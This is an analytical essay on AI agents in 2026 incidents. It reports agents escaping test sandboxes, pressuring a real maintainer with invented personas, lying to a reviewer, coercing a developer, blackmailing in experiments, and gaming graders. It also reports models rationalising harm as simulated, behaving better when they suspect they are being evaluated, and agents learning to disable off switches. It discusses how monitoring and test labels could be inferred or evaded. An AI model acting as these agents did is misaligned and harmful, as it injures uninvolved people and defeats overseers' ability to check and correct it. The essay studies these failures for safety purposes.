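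A third simulation recreated part of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. None of Anthropic's released models repeated the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack (score well by cheating instead of doing the task) repeated it in 38% of runs. The released models and the altered one were all given the same kind of simulated environment, so the result points to a cause in the model's motives.

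### The effect of added alignment training

Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it identified a training decision that probably made the behaviour worse. It had built training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible and the model earns reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind, and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and some weak evidence suggested that these alignment tasks made models lazy. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

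In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model saved midway through training and trained it on a wider range of alignment tasks. Anthropic then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy trained on the wider range of tasks about 2.8. This suggests that training can reduce the tendency to explain evidence away, though this was one comparison on a small set of scenarios.

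Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better still, at about 1.7 and 1.6. But several older models, including Opus 4.6, scored worse than Mythos 5 and yet took far fewer severely harmful actions in the simulated exercise. So biased reasoning, as this test measures it, can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Persistence and ability may also matter, because a model that gives up when it can't get an email address never has to decide whether to publish the package.

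### Checks from outside Anthropic

Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents. Other models graded most of the answers and replays, and Anthropic's staff could not check every grade. They trust comparisons between conditions more than individual percentages, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other. In longer replays, a Claude model also invented the tool outputs, which may differ from what the real systems would have returned.

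The replays also start from runs that had already gone wrong, with the model's earlier misconduct still in its context. A model may continue that pattern. The replays are therefore better evidence of what would have stopped these attacks than of how often an agent would start one.

Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions. Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, that a member of an online group tracking AI agents had correctly identified the package the model uploaded. This confirms that the package reached the public repository, but the package doesn't show whether the model believed its own account of a simulation.

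Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of updates did not include a report on the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed related risks for METR in October, but was based solely on Anthropic's August risk report. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has since begun receiving access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

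## Agents that go on after saying the harm would be real

The fullest evidence from outside Anthropic comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and had its own incident in July 2026. Its researchers later edited the record of that incident to make it clearer that the target was a real person. Claude Mythos 5 then said more often that an attack would hurt someone, but it attacked just as often.

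### The July incident

The test was again a capture-the-flag exercise. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%), so the number of runs explains little of the difference.

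AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that the models could download tools, and had not told them to use it only for that. AISI also had not falsely told the models that they had no internet access, as Anthropic had in its prompts, so Mythos 5 had less excuse for thinking that what it found was fake.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. The model invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

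Errors in some prompts contributed. These prompts put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so a model could not solve the exercise within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 runs with this error. But in other runs, models went beyond the exercise even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged GitHub, the website that hosted the project, to be "genuinely real". It still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. If so, a "live internet" label would have given it no new information, because its mistake was about the people using the website. Its lies don't show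 whether it thought the developer was real, because it would have needed to fool a character in the exercise too.

Outside experts disagreed about what the incident showed. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell focuses mainly on the people who gave hacking tools and internet access to a system built to find exploits. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing routes nobody had authorised. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the common failure in the recent incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

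Better monitoring might have ended the attack sooner, whatever the model believed, but it wouldn't show why the model started or whether better information about the developer would have stopped it.

### Sixteen clarifications

When a model's context fills up during a long task, the harness has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used this step to change what Mythos 5 knew. They produced a summary of the July run at the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live public internet, that the developers were not authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. Some clarifications removed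 details that the model had cited as evidence of a simulation.

They used each edited summary in two ways. In some trials, Mythos 5 resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the results of its tool calls so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked Mythos 5 directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was in scope. They ran 25 continuations with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16 clarifications.

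After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Preparing an attack counted as continuing, so not every run ended with malicious code on its way to the developer. The sample was small (25 runs), but if the true rate of continuing were below about 89%, a result of 25 out of 25 would occur less than 5% of the time.

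A direct order worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. One of the 16 clarifications had already placed the developers outside the exercise, so the order added little information. It probably worked because it was an instruction, or because it had its own heading.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's replays, in which a single line calling the target a live host stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. That line was in a fresh tool result, whereas the clarifications here were scattered through a long summary that also listed the attack among the model's next steps. The model might act on that summary for 50 turns. Mythos 5 may have been following its own plan and giving little weight to the clarifications. That would narrow the finding, but agents on long tasks routinely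 work from such summaries, and an agent planning something harmful will tend to write the plan into its notes.

Of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six often continued in circumstances where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. This gap between their answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but was slight or absent in Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that is unsure whether the developer is real may still say, out of caution, that a real person would be harmed.

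### A belief that follows the action

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, with a frequency of 90%, started from a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted the developer as a target. But many human programmers use such assistants. In terms of odds,

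new odds of a plant = old odds × P(file if planted) / P(file if real)

If the file is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds should not move.

Other arguments were circular. One was that the exercise must have a reliable solution, so the developer must be part of the exercise (34%), which assumes that attacking the developer is the solution. Another was that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger (17%). In a few cases, the model treated evidence against a simulation as evidence for one. For example, it counted independent sources agreeing on the date as a sign of a simulation, although a fake internet is more likely than a real one to contain contradictions.

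Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish, but they could not test this because they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

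They then took the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications and asked Mythos 5 about the developer again after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often the model said the developer was simulated. The new evidence did not justify this. Another model, which reviewed the tool results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning, found that the results counted against a connection between the developer and the exercise in 18 runs, made no difference in six, and supported a connection in one.

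This is a problem for the argument that foresight prevents damage, which assumes that an agent estimates the harm before deciding what to do. In these runs, Mythos 5 had already started to act, and its stated estimate shifted towards whatever would allow it to continue. A developer who gives such an agent an accurate fact cannot count on the agent still accepting it 50 turns later.

### GPT-6 Astra

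A model can also go ahead without convincing itself that the target is fake. In September 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated exercises modelled on the recent incidents. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, and the model appeared to have internet access by accident. The suggested next steps did not mention attacking an outside project. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra nevertheless tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

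GPT-6 Astra often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another. It sometimes attacked a target that it had earlier called probably real. It often wrote that it should treat the effects of its actions as real despite its doubts, but it did not consistently hold back. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude for much the same caution when a situation might be unreal.

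However, GPT-6 Astra was often right to be suspicious. In a later round of tests, Järviniemi and colleagues found that it correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up. If it was confident of this when it attacked, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real project. But some of its evidence was wrong. In one run, it called a 64-character string fake on the grounds that it had 63 characters. That could be an innocent miscount or another example of a model finding the evidence it needed.

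GPT-6 Astra's requests for permission are harder to explain if it was confident that nothing it did mattered. Souly and colleagues examined the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing. GPT-6 Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of these runs, whereas the two older OpenAI models never asked. The harness always sent the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, GPT-6 Astra treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. So the model had noticed that it might lack authority and asked about it, but then accepted a reply that didn't address its question.

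The researchers also added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. An instruction like this still applies if the model decides that the project is simulated, although the model disregarded it in those four runs.

### Why newer Claude models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 scenarios of this kind. They also classified the main reason each model gave when it did not complete an attack:

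| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

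GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no workable way to attack. A more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because the model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. AISI is less willing to credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was a test of alignment 45% of the time, and the newer models gave that answer much more often.

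A rough calculation shows how much work awareness would have to do on its own. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test of its alignment, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, about 60% of the time. Then

attack rate = (1 − share of runs with suspicion) × 60%

Suspicion alone would explain Mythos 5.1's 0.3% rate only if the model suspected a test in 99.5% of runs, and Opus 5's 1% rate only if it did so in 98.3%. Unless suspicion was that common, something else must also have lowered the rates, most likely training. The true share of runs with suspicion is hard to know because a model may suspect a test without writing that it does.

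Researchers can look inside a model for suspicion that it doesn't write down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post about Anthropic's published safety results, gives the share of audit transcripts in which a model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. These audits covered different situations, so the percentages can't simply be put into the formula, but they show that the trend is not confined to AISI's exercise. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often suspicion of a test affects Mythos 5.2's choices, but not whether this makes its behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much of a good score would remain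 in ordinary use.

### Believing in a simulation and believing in a test

In Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" experiments of 2025, a model controlled a fictional company's email, where it could learn that an executive planned to replace it and find a secret with which to blackmail him. The model blackmailed him more often in runs where it said the scenario was real than in runs where it called the scenario a test. By contrast, believing that a situation was unreal seemed to make Mythos 5 behave worse.

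The two results fit together if "this isn't real" can mean two things. It can mean that nobody will get hurt, which removes a reason to hold back. It can also mean that somebody is judging the model's conduct, which adds one. As a simplified model, suppose an agent goes ahead only if

value of success > P(real) × weight on harm + P(judged) × cost of failing the test

Let success be worth 10 and failing a test of conduct cost 100. The table gives the right-hand side for one agent that puts a weight of 100 on harming a real person, and for another that puts no weight on it:

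| What the agent believes | P(real) | P(judged) | Agent that cares | Agent that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, and nobody is judging | 0.9 | 0.01 | 91, stops | 1, goes ahead |
| Simulated, and nobody is judging | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2, goes ahead | 1, goes ahead |
| Simulated to test its conduct | 0.01 | 0.9 | 91, stops | 90, stops |

The blackmail results look like the last column, where the agent misbehaves when it thinks the situation is real and stops when it thinks someone is testing it. Mythos 5 looks more like the agent that cares, at least in Anthropic's replays that included the line about a live host. The 16 clarifications fit that agent less well, unless one accepts that Mythos 5 talked itself back into the belief in the second row.

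The models in the capture-the-flag exercises knew from the start that they were being tested, but they had reason to think it was a test of hacking, in which capturing the flag earns credit. That belief makes an attack more attractive. Suspecting a test of *alignment* seems to restrain them, so Järviniemi and colleagues measured this suspicion separately from the belief that the surroundings were simulated. On manual review, they found that the suspicion generally led models not to attack.

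The comparison has weaknesses. The 2025 result comes from sorting runs by what the model wrote, so something else that made the model more careful in some runs might explain both the remark about a test and the decision not to blackmail. The two sets of experiments also used different models and different temptations. And an agent that never mentions harm in its reasoning may not be weighing anything, in which case the formula describes its behaviour without explaining it.

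Agents have also tried to coerce people in ordinary use, outside any test. Anthropic describes an incident in which a volunteer who maintained matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision, which harmed his reputation.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. They note that OpenAI found simulation awareness at a rate of 0.76% in internal use of its own models, so models sometimes say this outside tests too.

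### Knowing, attending and caring

Before an agent holds back because of the harm it would do, it has to know that the target is real, attend to this when it chooses its next step, and care enough about the harm to give up some progress on its task. Very roughly,

P(harm stops it) = P(knows) × P(attends, if it knows) × P(cares enough, if it attends)

If the three factors are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, their product is 6%. Labeling every target perfectly would raise the first factor to 1, but the product would rise only to 15%. If the other two factors were 0.9, the same labels would raise the product from 32% to 81%. Channel knowledge therefore helps most when an agent already has the other two. Such an agent's accidents are also the most likely to be honest mistakes.

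AISI's direct questions measure something close to the first factor. With enough clarifications, Mythos 5 could say that a real person would be harmed, so a lack of information cannot explain why it carried on. Attention is harder to measure, but a model's reasoning gives some indication of it. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs in which it continued the replayed July attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

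A reminder at the right moment might help in those runs, but it would do less in the others, where the model considered the harm and went on. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 seldom stopped after admitting some chance of harm, and more often went back to insisting that the target was fake. It is therefore hard to tell how much Mythos 5 cares about real victims, because it rarely concludes that there are any. An agent that didn't care at all would have little reason to argue that its victims were simulated, unless it had learned that such arguments satisfy whoever reads its reasoning.

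Each failure calls for a different remedy. Labels and previews supply missing knowledge. A procedure such as BLACKSWAN, in which an agent looks for faults in its own plan, helps when the agent overlooks the harm and may make it harder to explain evidence away. Only training is likely to change how much an agent cares about the harm, but a limit in the harness works even if training fails. XenoSpectrum reports that attacks were less common when Mythos 5 recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. Developers should therefore give the agent relevant facts about the target while it is still choosing a plan.

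## Whether knowledge of training and oversight can be kept out

A developer can show an agent the facts about its target at the right moment without revealing who reads the logs or which behaviour earned reward. For the middle position to work, the agent must also not learn these things another way. It could infer them from its training data, from what the developer tells it about the target, or from which of its commands go through.

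### Piecing together scattered facts

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested whether models could act on descriptions seen only in training. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, answers every question in German. The test prompt asked for Pangolin's answer to an ordinary question without mentioning German. After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 gave the right kind of answer at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. With 300 different paraphrases, it reached 17%. When a model had to combine two documents, one naming the company that makes Pangolin and another describing what Pangolin does, the best score was 9%.

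They then trained two copies of a small model to write film reviews, with a prompt that named Pangolin. The reward had a flaw:

reward = positivity (0 to 1) + 10 × (1 if the review is in German, 0 if not)

The copy trained with the Pangolin documents included soon found the flaw. After 500 training steps it was writing in German 88% of the time, with an average reward of 9.16. The other copy was trained on the same documents except those about Pangolin, which made up less than a tenth of the total. It never found the German bonus, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. None of the documents described the reward. Descriptions of Pangolin answering in German were enough to lead one copy to the flaw, and removing them prevented this, at least for a small model with a single flaw to find.

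Removing every document that states a fact may not prevent a model from learning it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance and direction between "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement named the city. When asked which city it was, the model gave the right answer (Paris, for example) 56% of the time, without writing out any reasoning. In another task, models saw the results of individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time with 90% confidence. Of the models tested, 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models gave probabilities accurate enough to tell the two kinds of coin apart.

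A model might learn about oversight in the same way. From papers on monitoring, job advertisements and incident reports, it could form a fair idea that a safety team reads one run in fifty, even if no document says so. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage anything so complicated. The training sets in their experiments contained little besides the clues, whereas real clues would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared the two. Current agents are much more capable and can reason at length before they act, so the low scores from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to what today's models can infer.

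### Filtering the training data

Developers can still remove much of the explicit material. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens inside models, describes a project called Deep Ignorance, which filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. A follow-up removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This removed the unwanted ability with less harm to useful ones, and it worked better on larger models, across a roughly hundredfold range of scale. If that trend continues, filtering may work better than the experiments on scattered facts would suggest.

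The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also considers filtering effective against some unwanted abilities, but lists high costs, filtering errors and reduced data quality as obstacles. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experiments on training data are slow and expensive, so a developer who filters out the wrong things may not find out for a long time.

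The examples in these reviews mostly concern biological and cyber attacks. Facts about how companies train and monitor models would probably be harder to remove, because they appear in research papers, code, news stories and online arguments, and many of them are useful. Most people never need an assistant to explain how to make a pathogen, but a model can't help engineers write machine-learning software without the concept of a reward.

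Filtering seems more promising for specific details than for general knowledge. Filters probably can't keep a model from learning that companies train models by reward and read some of their logs, but a developer can keep private which runs her team reads and what it looks for. This requires people to limit what they publish, as well as filters. Anthropic's September assessment of the 2026 incidents reports which of its monitors would have caught each incident, and that a model's talk of a simulation misled one of them. Outsiders need this information to judge the company's safeguards, but a later model could also learn it unless somebody removes the assessment, and everything that quotes it, from the training data.

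### What training itself teaches

Even a perfect filter would not remove the effects of training on a model, and a model can infer facts about its training from those effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code. The models could then describe their own coding with statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

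Knowledge of what earns reward can arise the same way. Anthropic searched its training runs for mild cases of biased reasoning, in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. Late in Mythos 5's training, it found them in about 2% of episodes (an episode is one run of an agent on one task). In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check for the violation. In one example, it acknowledged that restarting a program was technically against the rules, but noted that grading depended only on the final state of a file. In another 16%, the model guessed what the answer key contained. Leaving the grader out of the system prompt would not have stopped the model from thinking about it.

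Training can also teach a model what sort of world to expect. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. Most of these episodes came from tasks in which the model operated a computer through its screen, and in some of them a flaw made the intended solution impossible. The model made up data, tampered with other people's accounts, or got around warnings. In one case it noted that paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card might be financial misuse, but did it because it was in "a sandbox anyway".

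It was right about the sandbox, which is part of the problem, because an agent that trains almost entirely on imitations can rarely learn the consequences of mistaking a real website for a fake one. Anthropic suggests that so much simulated training may bias its models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, but it did not show that this caused the Mythos 5 incident. In the kinds of task where the excuse was most common, its rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training, which would be unexpected if training were steadily rewarding it.

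Such a bias could be strong. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's training tasks involved a live system, and the model assumes the same rate for new tasks. If it then sees evidence that is 20 times more likely on a live system than in a simulation, its estimate of the chance that the task is live rises only to about 2%. If it knew that nine in ten of the tasks it now receives are live, the same evidence would raise its estimate to 99.4%.

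The most direct correction would be to tell the model that most of its training tasks were simulated and most of its present ones are not. Developers who strictly followed the middle position would withhold this, because it is a fact about training. They would also withhold the age of the model's training data, though knowing it might have helped Mythos 5 recognise the real internet. A model would not learn from either fact what its graders reward, so a developer could reasonably make exceptions for both.

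The alternative is to change the training. Anthropic has fixed or removed many of the tasks in which it saw this behaviour. Developers can also train a model to treat simulated people as it would treat real ones, which would make its guess about whether they are real matter less.

### What a "live" label gives away

The message about the target can itself reveal a test. Suppose half of all episodes are live and the other half are simulated tests. A developer labels every live episode "live", and also puts that label on a share *q* of the simulated ones. The chance that a labelled episode is live is then

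0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1 / (1 + *q*)

An agent also learns something from a missing label, because only simulated episodes lack one:

| *q* | Chance that a labelled episode is live | Share of simulated episodes with no label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |

A developer can't fully have both good tests and informative labels. If she never mislabels a simulation, the agent can identify every test. If she mislabels only some, the agent can still identify the rest. If she mislabels all of them, the label gives the agent no information, and it stays at the 50% it started with.

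An uninformative label doesn't necessarily make the agent careless. In the clean-up example, the agent should stop whenever the chance of a live target is above 1 in 401. At *q* = 1, it still estimates that chance at one half, about 200 times the threshold.

Trouble begins when live episodes are rare in the agent's experience. If *p* is the share of episodes that are live, the chance becomes

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

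If *p* is one in a thousand and the developer labels every simulation "live", an episode with that label has a 0.1% chance of being live, and an agent that simply maximises expected value will run the command. It will refrain only if the developer mislabels fewer than about 40% of the simulations. A developer who routinely labels training tasks "live" to make the agent careful could therefore teach it that the label is only weak evidence that an episode is live.

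This assumes that the agent weighs labels as statistical evidence, which real models may not do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, and not just what it writes. If so, a model might believe a false label within a single run even if its training gave it good reason to discount the label. It is hard to tell whether a model believes the label or is playing along, since it may write the same thing in either case.

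None of this affects a more basic message: "the harness will run your commands." A simulation runs commands too. When the agent writes `rm -r old_logs` in a practice copy, the folder disappears from the copy. The message is true of every live episode and every simulated one, so the chance that an episode is live stays at

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 50%

A developer can truthfully tell an agent that its outputs are commands, not illustrations, without revealing which episodes are tests. The statement would be false only in a test where the software records commands and never runs them, even on a copy. The statement would prevent the mistake of writing a deletion command as an example for someone to read. It would not have helped in the PocketOS accident, where the agent treated its command as one that would run but was wrong about which disk it would delete.

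The label also reveals less about whether an agent is being tested when some tests have real effects and some ordinary work takes place on copies. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access in the July tests, so an accurate label would have marked those episodes "live". Engineers also often do ordinary work on staging copies. Suppose again that half of all episodes are tests, that a quarter of the tests have real effects, and that a quarter of the ordinary work takes place on copies. If the labels are accurate, 75% of the episodes marked "live" are ordinary work and 25% are tests. If half of the tests had real effects and half of the ordinary work took place on copies, the label would still show exactly what the agent's commands could reach, but it would give no clue about whether anyone was testing the agent.

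After the incidents of 2026, few developers will want to run half their tests on live systems. But tests can have real effects without involving strangers. Testers could let an agent spend small sums of their own money, email colleagues who have agreed to it, or work on a disposable server. Such tests would make real effects weaker evidence to an agent that it isn't being tested, but they couldn't safely include the most destructive actions, which matter most.

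### Noticing a simulation and suspecting a test

Developers could also leave out the label and hope that the agent never asks. Many agents ask anyway, and they reach different answers. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated company in which employees' agents use Slack to assign them to projects. Two employees' agents learn from private messages that the employees refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, because he has harassed them. The agent running the discussion then presses the two agents for reasons. They can't be honest, keep the secret and get their employees the right projects all at once.

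Taraz and colleagues searched the reasoning of 350 agents, five in each of 70 runs, for signs that they doubted the situation. They separated agents that treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed, which they counted as suspecting a test, from agents that noticed only that the environment was simulated:

| What the agent's reasoning showed | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of a test | 90 | 26% |
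| Awareness of a simulation only | 38 | 11% |
| Neither | 222 | 63% |

The agents in the middle row had mostly noticed that simulated time moved forward by a few seconds with each tool call, so an agent could work out how many calls would fill four minutes. They got no further than that, so noticing a simulation doesn't automatically lead an agent to suspect that somebody is judging it, at least in its written reasoning. But most of the agents that did suspect a test (73 of 90) also reasoned about what the situation was for.

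The results varied greatly by model. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 suspicious agents, and GLM models accounted for 30 of the 38 that noticed only the simulation. A developer cannot assume that if one model accepts a test as real, another will too.

This kind of awareness is easy to overcount. An automated judge first listed 3,768 sentences that seemed to show it, but only 38% of them treated the world as constructed. Many of the others accurately described an agent's position, such as "I'm event-driven". An agent that says software wakes it when a message arrives is describing its harness correctly. That is channel knowledge, and a researcher who counted it as suspicion of a test would be confusing the two, which the middle position is meant to keep separate.

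Suspicion made little difference to honesty. Among agents acting for the two employees who wanted to avoid Bob, 83% of those that suspected a test made a false or misleading claim, compared with 74% of those that showed no awareness. Most of that gap arose because the DeepSeek models were more suspicious and more deceptive. The comparison included only 41 suspicious agents, so Taraz and colleagues could rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

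In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, by contrast, models seemed to hold back when they suspected a test of alignment. The difference may be due to what the agents thought was being tested. One of the DeepSeek agents wrote, "The test probably wants me to: NOT reveal the Bob reason publicly," and an agent that expects to be graded on keeping secrets has little reason to become more honest.

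Agents that reproduced part of the July attack on Hugging Face in a simulation made similar guesses. According to *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), they most often inferred that somebody was testing whether they would invent data when a task was impossible, and next most often that it was a test of ability or creative problem-solving. One model, GLM 5.2, decided that it was a test of ability, which encouraged it to try creative approaches outside the limits of its task. The study does not treat such beliefs as the main explanation for what the agents did. Still, agents that were not told what the test measured guessed, and some guesses made their behaviour worse. OpenAI's own agents needed to guess less in the real incident because they recognised the exercise as a well-known public test.

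Newer models may be more likely to recognize a simulation. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat. Grok 4.7 called its surroundings a simulation in 75% of episodes, compared with 7% for Grok 4.6 with the same prompt. Recognizing the simulation did not by itself make Grok 4.7 safer. In one set of six episodes, it shut off life support every time, and in five of them it had already called the setting a simulation. This result is hard to interpret, because an agent that had correctly concluded that nobody could die might shut off life support without being willing to harm a real crew. But it shows that a developer can't keep an agent from considering whether its situation is real just by not raising the question.

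### Checks that decide what runs

An accurate account of what happens to a command has to include anything that may stop it, such as a filter or a manager's approval, so an agent given that account also learns something about oversight.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied how such interference affects learning. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning assumes that the world carries out whatever action the agent chooses. They added a step in between. Write π for the agent's policy and *s* for its situation. The probability that the world carries out action *a* is then

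P(*a* is carried out) = P_A(*a* | π, *s*)

The function P_A can stand for a supervisor who overrides the agent, a filter that blocks certain actions, or damage that makes the agent's movements unreliable. If nothing interferes, P_A returns the agent's own choice. In the deletion example, P_A is the part of the harness that decides whether the command runs.

They found that the response depends on the learning method. Some methods look for whichever policy earns the most reward in practice, so they take the interference into account. Others, such as Q-learning, ignore it. Q-learning estimates each action's value from the times it was actually carried out, and assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action next time. It therefore learns the policy that would be best if nobody interfered.

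They tried both kinds in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies in the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random.

| Learning method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores changes to its actions | No | Yes |
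| Takes them into account | Yes | No |

An agent that ignores interference leaves its supervisor alone but does not foresee that it will damage itself. An agent that can foresee the damage also has a reason to escape supervision. In a third experiment, a supervisor tested the agent's policy in a simulation before allowing it to do the real task. One method that took interference into account learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit a flaw in the real task. The methods that ignored interference tried to exploit the flaw in both places and were caught. They earned less reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they may be preferable because their misbehaviour was obvious.

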